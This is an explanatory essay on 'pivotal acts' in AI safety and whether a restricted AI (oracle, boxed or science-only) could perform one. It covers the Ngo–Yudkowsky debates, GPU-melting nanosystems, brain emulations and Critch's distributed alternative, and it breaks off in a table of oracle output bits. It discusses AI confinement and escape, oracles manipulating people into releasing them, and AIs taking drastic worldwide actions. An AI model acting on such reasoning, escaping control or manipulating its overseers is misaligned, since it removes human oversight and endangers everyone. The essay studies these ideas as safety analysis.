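# What a pivotal act demands of an AI system, and whether a restricted system could supply it

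## The question and the ideas it rests on

In writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single action that makes a large and lasting difference to humanity's survival, typically by preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015. He expects that only advanced AI will make such an act possible, and that an AI strong enough to perform one would, by default, kill everybody. Many people have therefore hoped for a system with deliberate limits on what it learns, thinks about or may output, which would make it safer to run but leave it capable enough for the job. Nobody has shown that such a system is possible or impossible, and some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "the job".

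### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's definition appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend). Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon excludes most good things, even very good ones. If medicine defeats a disease fifteen years sooner, the far future looks about the same, whereas the survival of intelligent life from Earth would still make a difference. In conversation, people describe a pivotal act as one that upsets the gameboard, meaning that it settles the matter in humanity's favour or drastically raises the odds.

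Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to show where the threshold lies. The deck holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability), among many lesser cards. Researchers keep dealing until they turn up a red ace, which is good, a black ace, which is fatal, or some other card that ends the deal. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. Arbital calls a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable", but it is not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the deal by 1%. A chess program or a voice assistant is a low card that doesn't end the deal.

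He also calls the definition "guarded" to warn readers that they will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. The temptation arises when someone proposes a project because it might save the world, a critic shows that it wouldn't, and the proposer falls back on claiming that the project is still *relevant* through a longer chain of uncertain steps. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that only establishes whether chosen theorems are provable in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This AI would leave the world in about as much danger as before. One can argue that it advances mathematics and that mathematics helps with alignment, but mathematical progress and alignment research both have many other inputs.

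So the test is roughly whether an intervention would add to a large pool of contributions or bring about something that otherwise wouldn't happen at all. Suppose an AI worked out how to scan fifty human researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal even though the copies might still fail to solve alignment, because without the AI they wouldn't exist, and with it they would live through about 27 years of unhurried research per calendar day. A cure for cancer, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers) and a billion dollars made on the stock market all fail the test, and he considers them merely useful. His borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. He concedes that this sorting would be unnecessary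 if people had solid numbers for how each intervention changes the odds, but he doesn't expect anyone to have them.

People mostly stretch the term to cover delay. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to applying it to anything that holds up general AI (AI that can learn and solve problems across domains, as people can) by a few years or decades. One respondent answered that a limited delay does qualify if a second plan can turn the extra time into a good outcome. If that plan works provided humanity survives six years past the arrival of general AI, then six years are enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as anyone needs. Yudkowsky drew a similar line when someone suggested destroying every chip factory. He replied that a generation later the factories would be back, or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient. The other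 person wasn't satisfied, and had a point, because for someone who expects catastrophe within six months to two years, a ten-year delay means five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The definition can't settle whether that is pivotal, since the answer depends on how likely one thinks a solution is in ten years.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" could also refer to disasters. The Arbital page listed both an AI taking over the universe and the enhancement of human intelligence as pivotal events. That made a question like "what is the easiest pivotal act?" nearly useless, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the page so that pivotal acts are good by definition. "Existential catastrophe" became the term for the bad events, and "astronomically significant event" covered both kinds.

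Readers easily confuse a pivotal act with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the subject of a chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that the advantage is relative to circumstances, so a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not win it today. The holder of such an advantage may use it well, use it badly or not use it at all, whereas a pivotal act is something actually done, and is good by definition. It also doesn't have to involve dominating anybody, as the case of the fifty researchers shows. Still, the ability to perform a pivotal act may often come close to a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky granted that machines able to find and destroy AI chips worldwide could probably destroy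 other things too, or credibly threaten to.

### The acute risk period

A pivotal act is supposed to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. The period doesn't end when one careful team builds a safe system, or even when that team learns how to align a powerful one, because other teams are still at work. In a list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI hosts on its website, Yudkowsky argues that time is limited because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors gain the ability to destroy the world. He guesses that five other actors will have that ability two years after the leading actor does. If every powerful actor holds back, the deadline moves later, but he thinks it disappears only if hardware and software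 progress both stop worldwide.

In September 2021 he said that once general AI exists and its builders can scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, only a very few actors would have it for the first three months to two years. Somebody has to perform the act within that period. He described this as the best case, which already assumes that people have overcome a lot of other social difficulties. On the same day he guessed that it would take less than five years to go from general AI of roughly human level to AI that destroys the world if someone turns it up.

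These figures are judgements he offered no derivation for. In the list of lethal difficulties, the gap before the next project destroys the world is variously six months, a year, two years or three. It seems best to read the figures as an order of magnitude. They still constrain the problem a good deal, since a system that needs ten years of laboratory work before it can contribute would be too late, however safe it is.

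With the same goal in mind, MIRI had earlier recommended building "systems with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period". The reasoning is that capabilities beyond what the act requires add danger without helping to carry it out. At least two readers took the recommendation as advice to do the bare minimum of alignment work and deploy at once. MIRI wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* partly to explain that the minimum applied to the system's capabilities.

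An AI may not be needed to end the acute risk period. In 2021 Yudkowsky saw no pivotal act that humans could perform unaided, and said that if there were one, people could go and do it right then. MIRI has since become somewhat more hopeful about politics. One reason it gave for shifting its strategy towards policy in 2023 was that humanity might now take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period. In 2024 it announced that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If that worked, no AI would have to perform a pivotal act, at least while the shutdown held.

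Some people reject the pivotal-act framing. In the comments on the post about the term's meaning, one critic compared AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe through many interventions and layered defences, rarely through one strong move. The critic challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. They also suggested that alignment might increasingly benefit developers because aligned systems perform better, so developers would drift towards safety without any single event that anyone would recognise as decisive. A defender of the framing replied that AI is new and has its own causal dynamics, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence, and that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to predict when an exception will occur.

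The reply seems right about precedents. It is weaker against the power plant example, because whether many small improvements add up is the point in dispute. If they do, a restricted system could be worth having without doing anything pivotal, and it would have to meet a much lower standard. The post takes a middle position that is hard to argue with. Perhaps no single act has to do everything, but any collection of modest plans must together be enough to leave the acute risk period, and many vague plans are not enough even when combined.

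### Restricted systems and the conversations of 2021

Proposals for restricting an AI are older than the term "pivotal act", and three ideas recur in them. An oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. A simulated environment is a computed world or a formal domain, such as a system of mathematical axioms, in which the AI learns and runs without contact with the real world. The output channel is the route by which anything the AI computes reaches the world. The AI's builders can limit this channel by type, for example by allowing only a proof or a number, or by size, measured in bits. Wikipedia's article *Nick Bostrom* describes a scenario of Bostrom's that combines all three, in which an AI runs in a virtual reality and serves only as an oracle, giving limited replies to carefully defined questions so that it can't manipulate anyone. People have mostly asked whether such measures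 would hold, which is a separate question from how much useful ability the AI would keep if they did.

That problem became prominent in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, debated in writing on the chat platform Discord. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. MIRI published the logs that November with very little editing, as the first of a series that other researchers later joined.

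Yudkowsky argued that alignment is extremely difficult. He thought many people were optimistic because they supposed that some less dangerous use of AI would save the world, and he wanted to know which use they had in mind. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very hard, but he was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by the time it was needed. He wanted to establish that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent, with few goals of its own and little skill at pursuing them over long periods. His candidate for a pivotal act was making progress on alignment itself faster than humans can. He said his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific, and that the framing "builds in doom by default", though he accepted it for the discussion.

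In much of the debate that follows, Ngo describes a limited system, such as a theorem prover, a scientist working only from data that others collected, or an agent that loses coherence after a few days. Yudkowsky often grants that the limit would make the system less dangerous, then asks what anyone could do with it that would end the acute risk period. Later writers on restricted systems have mostly had to answer that question, which is one reason to start from these conversations. Another is that they spread the vocabulary. In the post on the term's meaning, the writer recalls first hearing people discuss pivotal acts in 2020 and seeing the phrase spread rapidly once MIRI released the logs. The writer thinks most readers picked it up from context and never read the definition, which would explain much of the stretching of its meaning.

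Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize the exchange by naming his "main" argument, because what he says in such debates depends on where the other person is stuck. His remarks there are best read as replies to Ngo.

### Safe enough and strong enough

A restricted system must be weak or narrow enough to run safely, but strong enough to end the acute risk period. Either demand is easy to meet alone, at least on paper. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of absolutely safe "AIs" that are useless for any pivotal act. In the list on MIRI's site, his example is a sponge. When Ngo proposed training agents that lack the traits they would need to pursue goals in the real world, Yudkowsky answered that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock were enough to save the world.

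In the list he adds that the act must also be something people can't do today, or there would be no reason to wait for AI. He claims that no act meets all of these conditions and that there is no reason why any should, because stopping every other project in the world takes a lot of power, and a system with that much power isn't safe by virtue of being weak. This is a strong claim to make about every possible act, though people have looked for one that meets the conditions and not found it, which is some evidence for the claim. But the argument treats power as more or less one quantity, and the whole hope behind restriction is that it isn't, since a system might be far beyond any human in one domain and helpless in the domains that would make it dangerous.

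The first question is whether any pivotal act needs only abilities that a system can have while remaining safe. If systems become able to perform the easiest pivotal act well before they can overpower people, a restricted system could be both safe and useful. If that ability comes only afterwards, restriction will leave the system either unsafe or unable to perform the act.

The second is how long the system must think. Some proposed restrictions limit its running time, and the work must also be finished within the window. Suppose, for illustration, that an act required thirty years of work by a human researcher. An AI would have to think 15 times as fast as a human to finish in two years and 120 times as fast to finish in three months, not counting time for experiments that can't be sped up. It would also have to keep track of the problem throughout. A system that loses track after a week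 would fail, even if its work during that week was brilliant.

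## Proposed acts and the abilities each requires

A few proposals recur in discussions of pivotal acts. An AI could destroy the hardware that other AIs run on, turn human researchers into fast-running software, help rival governments monitor each other, or produce evidence that frightens governments into stopping AI development. These acts require very different abilities. For each one, it matters whether the AI must form new scientific concepts, know how the physical world works, run experiments, model people or carry out the act itself, because a restriction on an AI usually removes at least one of these abilities.

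### Destroying the hardware

In Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI designs nanosystems, which are molecule-sized machines that copy themselves. They would spread through the open air and melt all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems run. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the example in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he didn't plan to do this. He was using it as a stand-in for another act, which he didn't name, because it had about the right level of both required power and political unacceptability. He thought the unnamed act would be easier to align, because nanosystems that find and melt chips have to operate in the complicated outdoors, so their builders would have to get a huge number of details right.

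The stand-in is therefore closer to an upper bound on the power needed than to a minimum. In his 2022 list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky calls it a slight overestimate. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking how anyone could use the resulting system to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, because the system either couldn't do anything so powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could.

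Melting the GPUs takes nearly every ability on the list. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected inventing nanotechnology to take abstract concepts that no human has yet. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't invent or use such concepts. Real tests would be expensive, and Yudkowsky thought full simulation would take an impossible amount of computation. Nobody could rehearse the act either, since the owners of the GPUs would notice the first failed attempt. Modelling people is the ability that matters least. Yudkowsky considers nanoengineering lethally dangerous, but less so than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. This is one reason he would rather ask an AI for nanosystems than for a solution to alignment.

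An AI could instead attack other projects through software, which wouldn't require it to invent new physics. One sceptic compared this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which hardware and software they were attacking, yet they destroyed only perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal version would have to reach every competitor's machines, including backups, spare GPUs in storage, and computers that never connect to the internet. A superhuman hacker might do far better than Stuxnet's makers, but it couldn't hack an unplugged GPU. The AI would have to attack again whenever the owners replaced their machines, so this looks more like a permanent campaign than a single act.

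### Copying human researchers

One proposed act uses whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, accurate enough to think as those people do. In Arbital's case of the fifty researchers, the AI can build molecular nanotechnology, but its builders don't let it model human minds in much detail. They ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them fast with as little error as possible, and it must design the device without simulating a whole brain as a test. In a more ambitious version, thousands of copies of the best available thinkers would monitor AI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happens, without destroying property on a large scale.

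This proposal is attractive because the AI only has to supply a machine, and the people copied into it can then handle whatever requires judgement about rivals, governments or human values. But the science is probably no easier than for the GPU-melting nanosystems. People don't yet know which details of a brain a simulation must reproduce. The obvious way to find out is to simulate one and see whether it behaves like the person, but Arbital's restriction rules out that test. The AI could perhaps check its method on small pieces of tissue or on animals, but it would then have to get whole human brains right the first time.

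### Monitoring and persuasion

In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo also suggested two acts that depend on governments. One is to monitor every project that might build general AI, well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. An AI that helped with this would need to know about chips, electricity use and software, and to notice when somebody was hiding something. As far as I can tell from the proposal, it wouldn't need any new science. It also wouldn't need any way to act on the world other than reporting what it found.

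Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave this way in history books, so full monitoring wasn't politically feasible, and any feasible monitoring would be too weak to prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He also said that the AI wasn't contributing much, and asked why people couldn't start monitoring immediately if it was possible at all, though he added that they shouldn't try because it would backfire. His political judgement dates from 2021 and is the part of his reply most likely to go out of date.

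Ngo's other suggestion was to give the main decision-makers arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would scare them into holding back AI progress. Yudkowsky equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst domain to try to align. That seems right for arguments, since an AI could make an argument more persuasive without making it more true. It seems less right for demonstrations, because if researchers set up a test in which an existing model does something alarming, and outsiders can repeat it, the model needs no skill at persuasion. A proof falls in between. A small program can check it, so nobody has to trust its author, but somebody still has to convince decision-makers that the mathematics describes real AI systems.

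The table compares what the AI itself would have to supply for each act. Ngo and Yudkowsky described most of these acts in a sentence or two, so many entries are estimates.

| Act | New scientific concepts | Physical knowledge | Experiments | Models of people | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanosystems that melt all GPUs | Many | Very detailed, including the open environment | Probably many, and expensive | Few | The AI's machines act worldwide, without a rehearsal |
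| Fast brain emulations | Many, in neuroscience and scanning | Detailed, mostly within a laboratory | Probably on tissue or animals | Brains as physical objects, with little about behaviour | The AI designs or builds the scanner, and the copies do the rest |
| Monitoring between the US and China | Few or none | Chips, electricity use, networks | Trials of the detection methods | Enough to spot concealment | Governments grant access and enforce the rules |
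| Persuasive arguments | Few or none | Little | None | Extensive | Governments act |
| Demonstrations of danger | Few or none | Depends on the danger shown | The demonstration is one | Few | Researchers run the test, and governments act |

The acts that require the least science from the AI require the most from governments. One commenter described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Restricting an AI reduces the technical ability available, so the people using it will probably need more political ability.

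### The argument that no weak act exists

In his list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal act is weak enough for a passively safe AI to perform, meaning one that can't do serious harm even if nobody has aligned it, simply because it isn't capable enough. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A pivotal act must stop every other group from building an AI that destroys the world, including groups that don't want to be stopped.
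2. Those groups are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If humans could do this unaided, they could do it now, and they can't.
3. So the AI must do something that people couldn't work out for themselves and aren't close to working out.
4. An AI that can do this is powerful enough to be dangerous, so its weakness can't be what keeps it safe.

The first premise mostly follows from the definition of the acute risk period, though "every other group" may be too strong. If an act left three projects running and all three took adequate precautions, the period could still end. The act only needs to leave nobody who both can and would build the dangerous system.

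The second premise is more doubtful, because people may lack things other than knowledge. They often know how to do something but don't do it because it would take too long, cost too much or require them to trust an enemy. An AI could help with any of these problems without having ideas that a human couldn't have.

Arbital's copied researchers think ordinary human thoughts, but fast enough to be pivotal. That speed also makes them powerful in other ways, since they could spend their extra years on weapons or on breaking into computers. We would trust them because we knew the original researchers, but we would have no such assurance about an unfamiliar AI of equal ability and speed. So the fourth premise still holds in this case, as long as "powerful" refers to everything a system can get done and not only to the quality of each idea.

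Cost is a better candidate. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and checking each one's records takes an hour a week. That would require 250,000 inspectors working 40 hours a week. No government is likely to hire that many, but an AI with the abilities of a competent clerk could read the records and output just a list of suspicious machines. Such a system looks fairly safe. But people would prepare records to deceive it, so it would need to be much cleverer than a clerk who deals with honest records. Somebody would still have to give it access to the records.

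Access depends largely on trust, and an AI might offer an assurance that no human inspector can, since a person can't be made to forget a rival's code. Two governments could let an AI examine the code, allow it to report only whether the project complies with an agreement, and then erase the AI. Each side would need to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with the AI, which is a difficult problem, but solving it doesn't obviously require superhuman ability.

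In a discussion with Ngo about an AI that only outputs short, high-level plans for humans to carry out, Yudkowsky said the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. A program that just printed an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world would be perfectly safe, he said. But if the plan was hard to find, the AI must have understood many complicated things about reality and steered through them accurately, and it would be very dangerous if it steered somewhere slightly different. If the plan was easy to find, Yudkowsky would want to know why people hadn't already made it, and would probably conclude that it couldn't save the world.

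This dilemma leaves out plans that are easy to find but too expensive to carry out, such as inspecting ten million chips. The dilemma is more convincing for nanosystems. Yudkowsky said that pivotal engineering takes noticeably more than human ability, and that otherwise he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly. He couldn't think of any pivotal act that someone barely smarter than a human could carry out, apart from building an aligned AI. Asking for only a small amount of superhuman work doesn't help much either. He noted that for people in the 16th century, a single mRNA vaccine would have been about as far out of reach as a hundred million of them, because they lacked the underlying ability to make one.

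Ngo thought that humans might help less general AIs achieve quite a lot by filling in gaps in their abilities. This is a reason to doubt the step from the third premise to the fourth, because an AI that supplies one superhuman component while people supply the rest might be too narrow to threaten anyone. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than humans at hacking or at understanding its operators. Another expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would already be far beyond humans at hacking. The argument about weak acts can't settle this disagreement, because its premises include the claim that an ability large enough to be useful is also large enough to be dangerous.

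The argument is strong against acts in which an AI and its builders overpower everyone else, because overpowering people is dangerous almost by definition. It is much weaker against acts in which most of the powerful parties cooperate and the AI makes cooperation easier to carry out or verify. Those acts could be weak in the relevant sense, but whether they could be pivotal depends on whether the powerful parties would agree.

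### Many institutions instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but argues that if it is so dangerous for one lab or one AI to change the world by itself, humanity should look for ways to make the same change through many people and institutions. He calls the change a pivotal outcome and the distributed way of reaching it a pivotal process.

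Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters can physically disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the result would be pivotal, and says the idea would need many more details and improvements to be adequate.

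He thinks the distributed route is safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't alarm everyone. A lab that intends to burn the world's GPUs gives other labs reason to fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to get there first. It also has to recruit people who will violate property laws and national borders for the greater good, and its own chief executive might wonder when those recruits would turn against the company.

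In an earlier post, Critch also criticised the reasoning that leads people to favour such plans. They argue that if the first lab with safe general AI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe, so the first lab must use its AI to stop them. Critch would replace "the lab allows" with "the world allows". On the way to general AI, a lab will probably develop abilities that influential outsiders had thought impossible, and it can show them these abilities and get their help with regulation. This is also a reply to the claim that humans could already do now whatever they can do without AI. The evidence needed to persuade the outsiders may not exist yet, and an AI could provide it just by being impressive, without performing any act.

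Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded gentle only because Critch had left it vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software to be formally unhackable, even against attacks that exploit physical flaws in memory chips. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are. He added that nobody can tell whether Critch has a less scary proposal until he describes it more specifically.

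Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter who knew about hardware thought that Yudkowsky had overstated the difficulty of security. Rowhammer, the memory attack he mentioned, requires the attacker to know the exact hardware and software and to run code on the target. Engineers can already build machines that resist such attacks, with code that nobody can modify and three separate computers that compare their results. However, these machines do simple, fixed jobs. A system that detects rogue AI would have to take in many kinds of data and receive regular updates, and another commenter argued that anything so complicated is hackable. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm, shield some computers from the pulse, or falsely signal that the emitter had fired.

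The same hardware specialist believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical warheads. If so, a network of emitters would be more or less a network of missiles. A false alarm would mean firing one at an innocent owner's computers, which could look like an act of war if the computers were in another country. Critch's process spreads the work among several institutions, which doesn't remove these problems but does give more people a chance to raise them before anyone installs anything.

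Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, posed the underlying problem in the title of a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Critch's immune system would need at least a detection method that rogue AIs can't deceive, legal authority to act in every country, and a shutdown method that rogue AIs can't evade. All of this has to be in place before the first AI that could defeat it. Legal authority seems the hardest of these for an AI to supply, while reliable detection seems the hardest for humans to supply without an AI.

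A defender of pivotal acts also objected that "safer" can mean two things: a policy may be less likely to cause harm itself, or it may make harm less likely overall. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that faulty tests might have done, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious lab that waits for many institutions to agree may avoid destroying the world itself, but a less cautious lab may then do so. The defender also worried that plans with many steps and participants make it harder to see which part matters most and where it might fail.

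An opponent replied that the concept of a pivotal act excludes useful plans, such as one with an 80% chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He estimated a 2–5% chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution, whereas the defender had used 10% as an illustration. These numbers are closer than the tone of the argument suggests, and any of them would justify having somebody work out which acts are possible while most of the effort goes elsewhere.

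### What governments would have to enforce

Monitoring, evidence and Critch's process all ultimately require governments to restrain AI development and keep restraining it. In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared this with controlling nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined a pessimist in the 1930s who predicted that, thirty years after the first bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards. Ngo couldn't have given a good counterargument at the time. Governments could only design effective controls once they knew the details of uranium enrichment. He expected that learning more about AI would reveal similar opportunities. For example, limits on computing power had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning made computing power so important.

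Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but gave reasons to expect less luck with AI. Not every country can mine uranium, and centrifuges remained hard to build outside the most developed countries. Bombs also don't produce more and more wealth as they are turned up, until at some unknown point they ignite the atmosphere. Ngo objected that nuclear power does produce wealth in a somewhat similar way. Yudkowsky answered that nuclear plants are more like narrow AI, because people can get more wealth by building more of them, and the plants have no dial that increases profit and then ends the world if turned too far.

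Ngo and Yudkowsky also considered how long control of the chips would last. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a fixed task by a factor of 44 in seven years. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 230 seven years later. Yudkowsky accepted that governments could keep an AI locked up for those seven years if they controlled all the specialised chips and allowed no public GPU farms. But he added two conditions that real AI doesn't meet: nobody could be tempted to turn up the AI's power, and everyone would have to know exactly where the danger began. He also worried that a change in methods as large as the arrival of deep learning would require governments to control individual GPUs. Monitoring every GPU is a much larger job than monitoring a few chip factories, so the monitoring AI would have to improve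 as the algorithms did.

Ngo was more optimistic about the power of large states, and thought the United States or China could put a lot of pressure on other countries. His example was Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind. He expected that if Britain had seriously tried to block the sale and the United States had seriously objected to the attempt, Britain would have given in. The example gives his view only limited support, because pressuring a close ally over one company is much easier than stopping a determined rival.

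Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined part of the conversation, said that treaties on biological weapons failed because they didn't provide for verification, which the great powers didn't care very much about. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. He suggested that the AI equivalent of the biological treaty would be "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles", after which everyone would secretly keep building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

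Shulman's comparison suggests a fairly simple test for any political agreement on AI. If the parties can't check whether others comply, the acute risk period continues, whatever they have signed. The test also applies to MIRI's more recent aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, which would replace the pivotal act with a political decision but would need at least as much monitoring. A restricted AI could plausibly make verification easier, but it couldn't make governments care enough to demand it. By Shulman's account, they didn't care enough in the case of the biological treaties. Soares thought much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about how easily politics, or AI that isn't frightening, could end the acute risk period.

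### How much time an act would buy

Thomas Cederborg disputes the usual assumption that there will be plenty of time to decide what to do next once all competing projects have stopped. He argues that stopping them removes only the time pressure from competitors, and that other pressures, which he calls internal time pressure, may still force an early decision.

Cederborg illustrates this with an invented AI that permanently shuts down every unauthorised project and guarantees that a later, far more powerful AI will pursue whatever goal people choose for it. Without this first AI, almost everybody would have died, so launching it seems to be a clear pivotal act. But internal time pressure forces people to launch the powerful AI very soon, with little time to examine the proposed goals. Nearly all of these would turn out well. The exception is a proposal to add up everyone's preferences after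 rescaling them so that each person's preferences have the same variance (statistical spread). Nobody has noticed that the resulting AI would gently reduce both suffering and the size of the population, and that humanity would die out over a few dozen generations with nobody objecting at any stage.

As a precaution, the people in the story give a simulated judge the power to veto the outcome, but their method of building it produces a mind so anxious that it is reluctant to object to anything. If the flawed proposal wins the political contest, the pivotal act will have only postponed extinction.

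Cederborg assumes that the internal pressure exists, so the story shows that an act could buy little time, but not how likely that is. One reader objected that a pivotal act must, by definition, buy ample time. Another cited Arbital's example of fifty researchers as a counterexample, and the first reader accepted the correction.

The candidate acts would give people very different amounts of time to think before a short deadline. If an AI melts the world's GPUs and people then have one month to decide, they get one month of thought. With emulations running at 10,000 times normal speed, each copied researcher would get more than 800 years in that month. Even that may not be enough. In another of Cederborg's scenarios, the AI uploads its designers and they still run out of time, because the pressure to decide never came from rival projects.

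## Kinds of restriction and what each takes away

Proposals for a restricted AI usually bundle several limits under one word, such as "boxed" or "oracle". The builders can limit what the AI learns from, what contact it has with the outside world while it works, what type and size of output it produces, how long an episode lasts (the stretch of work over which its rewards add up), and what earns the reward. These limits take away different abilities, so an AI with no outside contact may still have read everything people have written about each other, and an AI trained only on chemistry may still be running a laboratory. The designs below mostly assume that confinement would hold even against an AI much cleverer than its builders, but nobody has settled whether it would.

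### Training without people

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a science-only system called STEM AI. Its builders train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a neural network computes internally) to check that it reasons about nothing else. An AI without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people.

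Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, thinks such a system could still fold proteins, develop nanotechnology and help cure major diseases. He adds that the benefits might give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which they could use to pay for aligning other kinds of AI. If he is right, the system could still perform the two acts that require the most science, melting the GPUs and emulating brains. The restriction rules out persuading governments, and probably most monitoring, since an inspector has to think about what people might be hiding.

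Restricting an AI to STEM also rules out using it for alignment research. Hubinger says none of his other ten proposals has this limitation. STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it never thinks about humans, so it can't think about how to align an AI with them. He worries that its inventions would make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. The owners could concentrate on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but he finds it quite unclear how well that would work.

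Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (MIRI) make the general case against human models in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use the term mostly for anything an AI learns about how people judge things, such as a predictor of whether people will approve of a plan. Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its operators first test it on invented cities and review the designs. If the AI knows nothing about its evaluators, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what evaluators like, it may have found a design that pleases them but doesn't work.

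They also worry about ordinary programming errors. If a bug reverses the sign of an AI's objective, it is better for the objective to concern puzzles than human preferences, because an AI would need to know what people care about to cause the very worst outcomes for them. They also fear that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that an AI which predicts goal-directed people may develop goal-directed parts, though they think predicting people increases this last risk only slightly.

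Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the drawbacks of excluding human models. Even if an AI without them mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it isn't obvious how anyone would use those abilities to bring about a good future. Somebody would have to turn each useful task into an exact specification that doesn't refer to people, and such specifications usually leave out something that matters. Removing human models completely may not be possible either, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Today's leading language models also learned much of their science from human writing, so a developer who excludes that writing gives up the easiest known source of ability.

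Yudkowsky wanted something similar for a narrower purpose. In his conversation with Ngo, he guessed that the first workable alignment solution would be 98% keeping the AI away from topics it doesn't need that are close to dangerous inventions. The other 2% would be letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. For a science-only system that designs nanotechnology, that topic is nanotechnology, and leaving information about people out of the training material does little to make the system's work on it safe.

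### Narrow outputs

Builders can instead let the AI know anything and restrict what it may say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one message would get somebody to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no". People could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

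A choice among N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits, so a string of n symbols from an alphabet of k letters carries at most n × log₂ k bits. The last column of the table shows how many answers each output would require if each answer were limited to 5 bits, a limit that Armstrong and O'Rourke use as an illustration.

| Output | Calculation | Bits | Answers of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 listed options | log₂ 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |
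| A protein of 300 residues, from 20 amino acids | 300 × log₂ 20 | about 1,300 | 260 |
| A virus genome of 5,386 bases | 5,386 × log₂ 4 | about 10,800 | 2,155 |
| A report of 50,000 words, or about 300,000 characters | 300,000 × roughly 1 | about 300,000 | 60,000 |

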